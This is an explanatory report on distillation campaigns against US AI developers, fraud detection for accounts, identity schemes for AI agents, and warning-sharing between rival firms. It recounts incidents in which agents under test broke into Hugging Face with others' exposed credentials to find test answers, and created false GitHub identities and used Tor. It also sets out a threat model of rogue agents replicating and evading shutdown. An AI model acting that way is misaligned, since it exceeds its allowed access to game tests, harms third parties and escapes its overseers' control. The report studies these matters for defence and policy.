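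In the September report, Anthropic also makes a new kind of accusation. It alleges that Moonshot passed some requests from users of its chatbot, Kimi, to Claude, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and kept the exchanges as training data. It accuses DeepSeek of a similar practice and attributes more than 12 million exchanges to it in 14 days of July. Such requests are hard to recognise because real people wrote them for ordinary reasons. They can also contain users' confidential information. According to The Free Press Journal, one Kimi user, whom Anthropic judged likely to have links to China's army, asked whether a person tracked across hundreds of cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally, and the question ended up on an American company's servers. Exame notes that Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot had told its customers about the arrangement.

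On 30 September 2026, OpenAI described an attempt to copy its models in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. Its models record their reasoning in hidden text before they answer, and another model trained on that text can learn the method as well as the result. OpenAI says that the campaign's operators manipulated its models into reproducing this hidden reasoning, without breaking its encryption or entering a database. It saw 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* adds that OpenAI then found related prompts from a cluster of more than 15,000 users and had stopped them all by 28 July.

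Independent researchers confirm one part of this account, that the weakness was real. Tom's Hardware reports that a separate team tried a related technique on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July, and that it worked until the companies responded to the team's warning. It is less certain who exploited the weakness. OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but says it doesn't know whether all the operators belonged to one group. It didn't say how many of the users had links to Moonshot, or how often the requests succeeded. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the attribution.

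The campaign's timing also limits how much it could have helped Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, more than a week before the campaign peaked. Requests from the first half of July might have contributed to K3, but OpenAI says there were few of them. Requests made after the release could only have helped a later model.

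### Dates that don't fit

The US agencies make the broadest accusation. They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also list the American models they say each company copied, but some of these lists conflict with the models' release dates.

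The clearest problem is the agencies' claim that DeepSeek copied twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Three of the twelve came out after that period: Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. At least eight came out after DeepSeek had already released both V3, in December 2024, and R1, in January 2025.

DeepSeek could have used the later American models to update R1 and V3. It released a new R1 in May 2025 and new versions of V3 until December. In that case, the agencies gave the wrong end date. They may have made a similar mistake with MiniMax, which they say used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model. MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, about three weeks before Gemini 3 Pro came out, but it released an updated version in December.

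The agencies claim that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. This is possible, but Moonshot would have had little time. Fable came out in June 2026, export controls then interrupted access to it, and Anthropic announced only on 30 June that customers would get it back. Moonshot released K3 sixteen days later. The list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download under a permissive licence, so training on its outputs differs from using false accounts to reach a restricted model.

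This suggests that somebody compiled the lists carelessly, though it does not show that the companies are innocent. The agencies offer no evidence for the individual entries. Several companies support the general finding that large campaigns took place, but the claim that a particular model was trained on another depends on the agencies' word.

### How much difference copying makes

The accused companies have disputed some of the claims. Moonshot denied in July that it had created K3 by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. During peer review of a paper on R1, which *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers said they had not trained the model on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They conceded that R1's underlying model had learned from web pages, which may include text written by other AI systems. The Chinese embassy dismissed a related White House accusation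 in April 2026 as "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

Some researchers doubt that DeepSeek needed to copy. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, reviewed the paper. He told *Nature* that he couldn't rule out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's outputs, but that other laboratories' attempts to reproduce R1 suggested DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without them. He was discussing R1, so his argument doesn't establish what DeepSeek or anyone else did in 2026.

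The agencies, by contrast, call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' work, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The inference is weak because the number of requests measures how much a company collected and is a poor guide to how much its model improved. Some of the use wasn't distillation. The agencies themselves say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write its internal software. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of copied data, but DeepSeek's technical report had stated that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments on data.

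People can disagree about how much DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in Anthropic's February count matter, because the answer depends on the stage of training. If each exchange contained, say, 5,000 tokens, the total would be 750 million, or about one part in 20,000 of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V3. But models learn to reason and follow instructions in later stages, which use far less data. DeepSeek reported about 800,000 examples for one such stage of R1, so 150,000 well-chosen examples from a better model would be a substantial addition.

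Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, condemns the practice but wrote that copied models don't match the originals' full capabilities, though they can sell for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). CNAS (2026), an American think tank, worries more about the cumulative effect, since Chinese developers keep what they gain from each generation of American models. Just Security, which favours sanctions, accepts that the benefit of any one campaign is hard to measure from outside. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the copied data, and only the accused companies could do that for their own models.

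A developer can decide how much to spend on checks without fully resolving this dispute, but it should remember that the number of blocked requests is a poor measure of the harm prevented. Chinese companies also aren't the only ones to train on a rival's outputs, and a country limit would not stop a US company such as Elon Musk's xAI from doing so. Engadget notes OpenAI's statement that Musk admitted under cross-examination to using output from OpenAI's models to train xAI's.

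### Watching for misuse

Once an account is open, a developer can look for unusual behaviour. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the agencies' suggested warning signs, including use around the clock without idle periods, new subscriptions that reach their maximum almost immediately, and groups of accounts that act together. Anthropic has built software that looks for such patterns and for prompts meant to draw out a model's reasoning.

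The simplest approach would be to limit how much each account can use. Anthropic's February figures show why this would probably miss a campaign:

16,000,000 exchanges ÷ 24,000 accounts ≈ 670 exchanges per account

A programmer who works with an AI coding tool could easily send that many requests in a few weeks. If the developer set the limit at 1,000, the average fraudulent account would stay under it. But the number of exchanges per account varied widely. Moonshot used only "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, which would average 6,800 per account if there were 500. The later campaigns vary even more.

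| Campaign | Accounts or users | Exchanges or requests | Average for each | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported February 2026 | about 24,000 | over 16 million | about 670 | Anthropic |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June 2026 | over 25,000 | 28.8 million | about 1,150 | Uren |
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | over 3,500 | over 151 million | about 43,000 | The Straits Times |
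| Moonshot's relayed customer requests, ten days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | about 56 | Tom's Hardware |
| Attempts on OpenAI's hidden reasoning, 24 and 25 July 2026 | over 4,000 | 16,000 | about 4 | The Tribune |

A limit would have caught the larger Alibaba campaign, whose accounts averaged about 470 exchanges a day for three months, but not the attempts on OpenAI, where each user made about four requests in two days. Limits still have some value because they force a copier to obtain more accounts. With a limit of 100 exchanges per account, collecting 16 million would take 160,000 accounts. That would deter a copier only if each account were costly to open. Honest customers would also run into the limit every day.

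A developer might instead build a more sophisticated test that looks at prompts, timing and payment. When fraud is rare, even a very accurate test can flag more legitimate accounts than fraudulent ones. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts and 24,000 of them, about one in 400, are fraudulent. Its test catches 95% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

- Fraudulent accounts flagged: 95% of 24,000 = 22,800
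- Honest accounts flagged: 1% of 9,976,000 = 99,760
- Fraudulent share of all flagged accounts: 22,800 ÷ 122,560 ≈ 19%

So about four out of five flagged accounts belong to honest customers. Banning every flagged account would remove nearly 100,000 honest customers and still miss 1,200 fraudulent accounts. Reviewing each one for ten minutes instead would take more than 20,000 hours, or about a year's work for ten employees. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the fraudulent share of flagged accounts to about 70%, which is still too low for automatic bans.

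Some honest customers will trigger false alarms repeatedly while others never will, because some use the same methods that the Frontier Model Forum associates with copying. For example, a university group may ask a model to grade thousands of answers and explain each grade, or a company may run an automated service all night.

The agencies suggest that a developer that suspects copying could vary its answers, limit the depth of the reasoning, or move the customer to a weaker model without notice. Secrecy makes sense against a copier, who would open a new account if told. But if most suspects are honest, most of the people who secretly receive worse answers have paid for better ones, and they can't appeal a decision they don't know about. Asking for further identification would be fairer at this stage, and the developer could keep the hidden measures for accounts with stronger evidence of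 copying.

Links between accounts usually provide stronger evidence. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, behaved identically and kept to coordinated times. A test that is unreliable for one account can be quite reliable for a group of linked accounts. For example, if a developer applies the test above to 20 accounts that use the same card, the test should flag about 19 of them if they are fraudulent. If they are honest and the errors are independent, the test will usually flag none, and the chance that it flags three or more is only about 0.1%.

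The calculation depends heavily on the errors being independent, and they often won't be. Twenty employees of one company may share a payment card, a network address and an automated program that sends requests all night. The test could then wrongly flag all of them for the same reason. Before it acts, the developer should look for a second kind of evidence, such as a false name or a link to a network it has already banned, and ask the company to explain.

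Copiers also try to keep their accounts from being linked. Moonshot used several types of account, which Anthropic says made its campaign harder to recognise as a single operation. Resellers mix copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers, and Uren finds professors, students and hobbyists among the people in China who use these services. A developer that shuts down a reseller's accounts also cuts off these users, who are breaking Anthropic's country rule but mostly aren't copying anything.

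A developer can link only the accounts it sees. If a copier opens half of its accounts through a cloud provider, the provider's records, not the developer's, show the shared payment card for that half. If the copier spreads its accounts across several developers, each may see a group too small to notice. The agencies therefore urge developers, cloud providers and aggregators to compare what they find.

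## Checking who answers for an AI agent

The checks described so far assume that a person or company decides what each account does. That assumption failed when an agent with its operator's genuine credentials ordered Amazon servers that nobody had approved. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite a report by the network company Cloudflare that requests from AI agents have risen by over 1,700% and that more than half of internet traffic now comes from non-humans.

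An agent can hold valid credentials, pay its bills and spread its requests over several providers. A human fraudster can do this too, but agents are much harder to count. Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* describes an agent as a script that repeatedly calls a model. One script can call several models, and several scripts can share a model, so a provider may not know whether it is dealing with one agent or many.

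Some agents may be what Pearson calls "untethered", meaning there is no practical way to trace their actions to an accountable person or organisation. An agent's owner may have died, released it on purpose, or hidden behind a shell company with no money to pay a claim. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes how such an agent could earn enough to cover its own costs and move between hosts, which would make it hard for any single company to shut down.

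### What a provider would need to know

Suppose an agent asks a cloud provider for ten servers. The provider would want to know which agent this is, what model it uses, who is responsible for it, and whether that person allowed the purchase.

An API key travels with every request, so anyone who copies it can use it. A signed request is safer. The agent's operator creates a pair of linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. For each request, the operator's software uses the private key to compute a signature from the request's contents, and the provider checks the signature with the public key. If anyone has altered the request, the check fails. The private key never leaves the operator's system, although a thief who breaks in could take it. The provider still has to find out who holds the key and what the agent may do.

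Delegated permission restricts what the agent may do. The responsible person gives the agent a token with limits instead of a full login. For example, the token might let it rent up to $50 of servers from one provider before Friday. She can withdraw the token at any time, but this works only if the provider checks whether it is still valid. A limit like this would have stopped the agent that ordered too many Amazon servers, but not an agent that had opened another account elsewhere with its own money.

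Hadfield and colleagues propose connecting each agent to a person through a registry that works somewhat like car licence plates. The design came out of an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators. An agent's owner would register it with a third party and receive a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". A seller could see that a responsible person exists without learning their name, and could ask the registry to trace them if something went wrong. For riskier purchases, such as renting AI chips, the seller could also ask for parts of an "agent profile" listing the underlying model, the tests it had been through, the owner and the agent's permissions.

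In standard usage, "pairwise" means that each seller sees a different identifier for the same agent. This protects the owner's privacy, because sellers can't combine their records to follow her purchases. It also keeps two cloud providers from noticing that one agent is renting from both. The registry could tell them if its rules allowed it, so whoever sets up such a registry will have to decide when a provider may ask.

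| What the provider wants to know | How an agent could show it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Which account is asking | API key or access token | In use |
| Whether the request is genuine and unaltered | Digital signature | In use for ordinary cloud software; no common register links the keys to agents |
| What the agent may do | Limited token that the owner can withdraw | In use for ordinary software; Hadfield and colleagues say standards for agents partly exist and are partly proposals |
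| Which agent it is, and who is responsible | Registered identifier | Proposal |
| Which model it uses | Agent profile | Proposal |

Some proposed identifiers do not lead back to a person. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes giving agents their own identities on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls, so that they can own assets and trade as humans' economic peers. Such an identity could show a provider that the same agent had returned and had paid its earlier bills, but the provider would need more information to find someone to sue.

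Copying agents complicates all these schemes. Hadfield and colleagues want a registry to record when someone copies an agent or merges it with another, and to handle agents that exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. A provider can't tell a copy from the original if both use the same private key. Requiring every copy to register may produce far more registrations than anyone can check.

### Tracing the break-in at Hugging Face

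In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open models, to look for the answers to their test. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI was both the developer and the user of the models, which should have made the break-in easy to trace.

The models ran on OpenAI's own computers throughout, but Hugging Face didn't see an intruder using OpenAI's name. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents used login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet. They also ran commands from a virtual computer that a customer of the cloud company Modal had rented and left open to anyone, and stored files in a customer's account at another company, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1". An identity check on any of these accounts would have found a real customer who had merely been careless. *Hugging Face drops in-depth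 hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents broke into four accounts at four outside services in total.

| Date in July 2026 | What the companies knew |
|---|---|
| 9–13 | Agents act against Hugging Face |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in and says that an AI agent carried it out |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asks whether its own data is affected |
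| 19 | OpenAI's monitoring detects unusual activity on its own network, with no known link to Hugging Face |
| 20 | The two companies compare evidence and find the link |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had reported the break-in to law enforcement but didn't know which model the agent used, or even whether it was a commercial model or one that anyone can download. The company did have plenty of evidence about the agent's actions. Its later account, quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, reconstructs about 17,600 of them from logs that the agent left on a code sandbox, a rented space for running programs.

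OpenAI made the connection almost by accident. While investigating its own network on 20 July, it found Hugging Face credentials among files from the Organization 1 account and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in, and told OpenAI that its own investigation had turned up the same account and the network name of an OpenAI server. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave in August, this was when OpenAI realised it was the source.

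The companies found the origin four days after the public announcement and about eleven days after the first action that Hugging Face could reconstruct. They had been in touch since 17 July without knowing they were investigating the same event. Earlier warnings at OpenAI might have shortened the search. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had raised an alert about the agents' behaviour on OpenAI's network, but the staff on call decided the test could continue.

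Several other firms had to help. Modal confirmed that the agents had used a customer's machine but had not broken into Modal's platform. JFrog, whose software the agents had exploited at OpenAI, worked with OpenAI to check the repairs. OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help confirm what the models had done on both companies' networks (OpenAI, 2026).

When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their safety filters blocked many of its requests because the filters couldn't distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines. A trusted-access programme might have helped, but only if Hugging Face had passed the vetting before the break-in.

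Agent identifiers would probably not have prevented any of this. An agent using someone else's credentials has no reason to attach its own identifier, and Hugging Face would have taken it for the person whose credentials it had. Refusing all automated requests without a valid signature would have made it harder for the agents to get in, but also for honest customers whose software didn't yet sign its requests. OpenAI could have gained more by recording which test run sent each outgoing message, since it could then have searched those records on 17 July.

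The delay would have mattered more if the companies had been rivals or their governments hostile. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) concludes that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. The need to establish who was behind an attack also emerged as a main concern in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue agents. In July, OpenAI came forward within a day of finding the link, but a company that feared sanctions or a lawsuit might not have done so.

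### The British agents on GitHub

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident later that month. This time the tester traced the activity before the outside platform had to. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with several models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

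One agent created several false identities on GitHub, a platform where programmers share code, and used them to press a volunteer to accept a malicious change to a public project. The volunteer refused. The agent also used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. To GitHub, this would have looked like several people in unknown places. The behaviour began on 25 July. The agent's traffic set off an alarm at AISI on the morning of 28 July, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour.

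Before publishing its report, AISI told GitHub what had happened. GitHub confirmed that some of the agent's actions had broken its terms of service. The two organisations then removed what the agent had left behind and notified the users it had contacted. AISI also approached other affected parties and says it found no evidence of real harm.

This was a good response, but it depended on AISI noticing. GitHub could have closed each false account without learning that a British government laboratory was responsible for them all. Closing accounts one at a time might also have missed later agents, because the first agent left public notes on how to reuse its accounts, and other agents followed them. An identifier that named only the model would have led GitHub to Anthropic, even though AISI had set up the test, allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour.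 A provider therefore needs to know who is running an agent as well as who made its model.

### Agents that rent their own computers

In both incidents, someone who owned or controlled the computers could stop the agents by shutting the computers down. An agent that copied itself onto rented machines would be harder to stop. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined this possibility in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). In its scenario, agents get hold of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), earn money, acquire chips, make more copies and hide from the authorities.

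METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale. It estimated that agents could earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year by taking 5% of the market for email scams in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. Agents might have difficulty buying chips because they are not legal entities, but METR thought they could probably use shell companies to get past basic customer checks. They could also buy gaming chips from shops. METR estimated that these chips made up about a tenth of the computing power then available for running models. It also thought competent agents could hide most of their machines by spreading them over many small sites.

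Some of these abilities already exist separately. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that models can rent cloud servers and copy their own weights out of systems with simple security. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that an agent with cryptocurrency can, in effect, buy computing power. Doing all of this together for months, while companies and police try to stop it, would be much harder.

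Providers could refuse to rent to such agents, but a group of them can get fairly big before a provider notices anything unusual. Growth does make a group easier to notice, because it needs more chips, makes more payments and attracts more complaints. Large models are also expensive to run. If a model's weights take up 5 terabytes, one copy needs at least 63 Nvidia H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each, or eight standard servers with eight chips each.

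- Cost of one copy: 64 chips × $3 an hour × 720 hours ≈ $138,000 a month
- Copies that $100 million a year would pay for: about 60, on 3,840 chips
- Chips at each provider, if the agents use twenty: 192

Each copy could serve many agents at once. Yet 192 chips is an ordinary order from a mid-sized software company. It is also well below the limit of about 750 chips in the November 2026 export rule, which covers only companies from certain countries. The threshold that Egan and Heim proposed would not help either, because a single copy would take more than twenty years to perform as many operations as the training of GPT-4 did.

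A provider would have to check much smaller customers to find such agents, and some providers won't. An agent could also use chips that it or a human helper owned, or machines it had hacked. So refusing to rent would probably limit how many copies exist and how fast they multiply, but not eliminate them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* claims that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once a system can reliably replicate. This seems too strong, because the system would still have to spend resources to replace each server. But RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

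### Should lawful agents be allowed to trade?

Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI policy in 2025, thinks that agents without owners are inevitable and that banning them all would be a mistake. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he argues that if agents can't earn money legally, more of them will commit crimes, much as the war on drugs worsened some of the harms of the drug trade. He would give every agent a lasting identifier and require that any agent working for a person be traceable to that person. An agent with no owner could still do business as long as it obeyed the law, but if it committed crimes, companies would refuse to deal with it and its assets would be frozen.

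Ball also suggests the identifier could belong to a whole model family, so that serious crimes by some agents would shut out every ownerless agent using the same model. He hopes this would give agents working at AI companies a reason to make their successors behave well. But it would also punish agents that had done nothing wrong, and it assumes that agents care about what happens to others running on the same model.

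Ball's argument depends on agents preferring legal work when they can get it. He admits that he doesn't know how much lawful business or crime they would do. The threat of exclusion is also weak if an excluded agent can copy itself and register the copy under a new identifier. Pearson considers making agents deposit money when they register, which would make a new identity expensive. An agent with no owner would then have to operate outside the legal economy until it could earn or borrow the deposit.

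The privacy objection is serious because Ball's system would need unique identifiers for human users as well as agents. A registry that connected people to their agents could reveal what they read, bought and asked about. Hadfield and colleagues would have a neutral third party hold this information and release it only through a proper legal process. That would protect people from businesses that want to look them up, but less well from hackers or from a government that can set its own rules for access.

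Ball wants to protect anonymous speech, and would let a social-media user prove that she is human without giving her name. But he would not allow anonymous cloud accounts with access to large amounts of computing power. This distinction is sensible at the extremes but harder to apply to a dissident whose agent collects documents and publishes them under a pseudonym. Ball says that everyone who deals with an agent should be able to see whose it is, which would expose her. A registered pseudonym would hide her from the websites her agent visits, but she would still have to trust the registry.

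An agent on privately owned chips doesn't need a cloud provider, so it can avoid cloud providers' identity checks. Pearson acknowledges this problem, along with stolen credentials and providers that don't comply, and concludes that registration would mainly catch agents that were already mostly law-abiding. She cites a proposal by the economist Shruti Rajagopalan to treat an unregistered agent like a ship without a nationality, so that any lawful provider may turn it away. An agent with its own chips would still need electricity, an internet connection and customers, so being turned away could raise its operating costs. The proposal would also affect hobbyists who run harmless agents at home and see no reason to register them.

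### What a cloud provider owes a customer that may be an agent

A provider may begin to suspect that no human is in charge of an account, even though its bills have been paid for a year and nobody has complained about it. The law offers little guidance here. *Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI* examines which government agency would have to act, and its author found little discussion of the legal position, even for a rogue AI running on Amazon's cloud.

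Checking that the customer is a real company may not be enough to establish who answers for an AI agent. Hadfield and colleagues describe bills in Argentina and Delaware that would create companies for AI agents to run. If these pass, an agent could rent servers through a properly registered company with accurate papers. The provider would know who owned the company, but the owner might not know what the agent was doing.

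A provider could reasonably require every large account to name a person who can approve purchases and answer urgent questions. If the provider became suspicious, it could ask that person for a fresh approval. This would often help the customer too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that keep running and using resources in an organisation's name when the organisation believes it has shut them down, and the organisation would presumably want to know. An agent could pay someone to answer the telephone, but the provider would then at least have a person who had accepted responsibility.

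If nobody answers, the provider should be slower to cut off a customer whose machines are causing no apparent trouble than one whose machines are attacking others. An agent might be managing the website of a small firm whose owner is in hospital, and deleting the firm's servers could ruin the business. The provider could refuse to rent the firm any more machines, give notice, and later suspend the account while keeping its data. If there is good evidence of an attack, the provider should disconnect the machines at once and save the records, because other companies may need those records to trace the source.

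The provider can do this only for its own machines. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that if the agent has copies elsewhere, nobody has the authority to shut them all down.

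## Sharing findings between rival firms within competition law

A provider can't disconnect machines that a suspicious customer rents from another company, but it can warn that company. The two are often rivals, and competition law limits what rivals may tell each other and what they may agree to do about a customer. In AI, the main arrangement for passing on warnings is an agreement that the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025.

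### The Forum's agreement

The Forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run the three largest cloud businesses, so the group includes companies that rent out chips as well as companies that sell access to models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, every member signed, and the agreement covers three kinds of information:

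- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in models, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards).
- Threats are attempts to manipulate a model or get unauthorised access to it, including who may be behind them and the technical signs they leave.
- Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons.

A warning about false accounts would qualify only if the accounts counted as a threat. Someone who uses a stolen API key clearly has unauthorised access, but this is less clear for a reseller that pays for accounts it opened under invented names.

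Only members of the Frontier Model Forum may take part in its information sharing, and they may use what they learn only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving threat detection, testing models and fixing a member's own systems. The list does not include using the information to win a rival's customers. The Forum says it has also built legal and technical systems to keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law, but it gives few details.

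The only public evidence that the exchange works is the Forum's own account, which is general. In February 2026 the Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. It had used the material to write guidance and build test sets for "dual-use" prompts, questions about biology or computer security that could have a harmless or a harmful purpose. It did not say how many warnings members had sent, which members had sent them, or whether anyone had closed an account as a result.

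The agreement lets members exchange warnings, but its published terms do not require them to verify their customers or to share the warnings they have. Meserole, the Forum's executive director, called it a "voluntary information sharing side agreement" in *The AI Security Landscape*, his June 2026 testimony to Congress. A member could read everyone else's warnings and contribute none, which is one reason firms may spend too little on checks.

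The Forum's membership leaves gaps too, because copiers also use aggregators and smaller cloud companies, most of which are not members. The Forum plans to try sharing findings with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models.

### Sharing information about copying

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the Forum to share information about adversarial distillation. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to the Hindustan Times' reprint, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Anthropic's involvement is plausible because it had said publicly in February that it shared technical indicators with other developers. The report relied on unnamed people for its claim about Google.

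Unnamed people also said that US officials think unauthorised copying costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, and that the companies were sharing relatively little because they didn't know what competition law allowed.

Lawyers have reason to worry more about distillation than about ordinary hacking. If Google warns OpenAI about a computer virus, neither company gains much at a competitor's expense. A warning about copying models may keep a dangerous model without safeguards off the internet, but it also protects both companies from a cheaper rival. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under competition and export-control law, and added in a footnote that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

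The White House has offered developers help but no exemption from competition law. In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, Kratsios, the president's science adviser, promised that the administration would tell American developers who was behind foreign copying campaigns and what tactics they used. It would also develop best practices with the industry and help companies coordinate their defences. Bloomberg Law's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called this the first major US response to the developers' complaints. In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a warning that partly fulfilled the promise to share tactics.

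But a memorandum can't change competition law. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* notes that a House bill on model theft would create a confidential channel for developers to inform the government, but does not deal with sharing among developers.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

In its May 2026 brief, the Forum distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is the ongoing, usually voluntary exchange of knowledge that may prevent future harm. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority after a particular event, generally because a law requires it. Incident response means containing an event and recovering from it.

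Hugging Face was reporting an incident when it told law enforcement about the July break-in, and its staff and OpenAI's were responding to one when they compared evidence on 20 July. Information sharing might have meant OpenAI telling other companies in June, before any break-in, about the behaviour that set off its first alert.

The Forum doesn't want participation in a sharing scheme to trigger a duty to report. If every warning about a suspicious server counted as a report to a regulator, company lawyers would want to establish the facts before anyone sent it, and by then the copier might have moved to another server. The Forum's members would bear any reporting duties, so they have an interest in keeping those duties narrow. The argument is still convincing for minor warnings, but it is weaker for serious incidents, because a company may not volunteer news that embarrasses it.

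### One warning from start to finish

Suppose a developer called Alder finds 62 accounts that sign in through the same rented server. Sixty of them send nearly identical prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning, and the names on their payment cards don't match the account names. The other two look like ordinary customers. Alder wants to warn a rival, Birch.

Alder first removes whatever Birch doesn't need.

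| What Alder knows | Whether to send it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The server's network address and the dates of use | Yes | Birch can search its own records for them |
| How the accounts behaved | In general terms | Birch needs to know what to look for |
| 60 of the 62 accounts looked fraudulent | Yes | Birch can judge how reliable the address is as a sign of abuse |
| Customers' names, email addresses and prompts | No | Birch can search without this personal data |
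| What the customers bought and paid | No | Rivals should not exchange this |
| What Alder plans to do about the accounts | No | Birch might take it as a proposal to do the same |

Alder then states how confident it is and why. Security teams often send warnings in a standard format called STIX, which has fields for a confidence score from 0 to 100, the dates the warning is valid, and whether the sender has withdrawn it. Alder also marks how widely Birch may pass the warning on, and sends it to Birch's security staff rather than its sales department, which has no reason to see it.

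Birch searches its sign-in records for those dates, finds 25 accounts that used the server, and investigates them using its own evidence. Eighteen behave as Alder described and have false names, so Birch closes them. Five belong to a small software company that rents space on the same machine, and Birch leaves them alone. It can't decide about the last two and asks their owners for identification.

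If Birch had banned all 25 automatically, it would have cut off the software company for sharing a server with a fraudster. This problem is common because mobile phone operators also put many unrelated customers behind one network address. When fraud is rare, even a good test flags many honest customers.

Automatic bans can also create false confirmation. Suppose Birch bans an account because of Alder's warning and reports the ban to the Forum. Alder sees that Birch has banned somebody using the same server and becomes more confident in its suspicion, even though Birch had no evidence of its own. To prevent this, companies should state in every warning whether they found the evidence themselves.

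A week later, Alder may learn that the hosting company gave the address to a new customer halfway through the period. Alder then withdraws or corrects the warning, and Birch reviews every account it treated differently because of the warning. Birch can do this only if it recorded which warning led to which decision. If Birch passed the warning to anyone else, it also has to pass on the correction.

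Customers may appeal, and Birch can't tell them much about evidence that only Alder has seen. This is another reason for Birch to act only on findings it can explain on its own.

Finally, the warning expires. Thirty days might be reasonable for a rented server, which could have a legitimate user next month, while the number of a forged passport could remain useful for years. If warnings never expire, the list keeps growing and catches more and more innocent people who use an address that was flagged before they had it. The Forum also warns that participants may be overwhelmed by information too vague or trivial to act on.

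### Comparing lists privately

Alder and Birch may each have thousands of suspects and want to know which ones they have in common. Neither wants to hand over its whole list, since many customers on it will turn out to be innocent.

Alder and Birch could run each entry through a hash function and compare the resulting strings. A hash function is a public formula that always turns the same input into the same string and is hard to reverse. This doesn't protect short entries. The older type of internet address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so Birch could hash every one in a few minutes and look up Alder's strings in the results.

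A better method is private set intersection, which lets two parties find the entries that appear on both their lists without revealing the others. In one common version, both firms convert their entries into numbers in the same way. Each firm picks a secret number, raises every entry on its list to that power, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by an agreed prime number. The firms swap the resulting lists. Each repeats the calculation on the list it received, using its own secret number, and returns the results in the same order.

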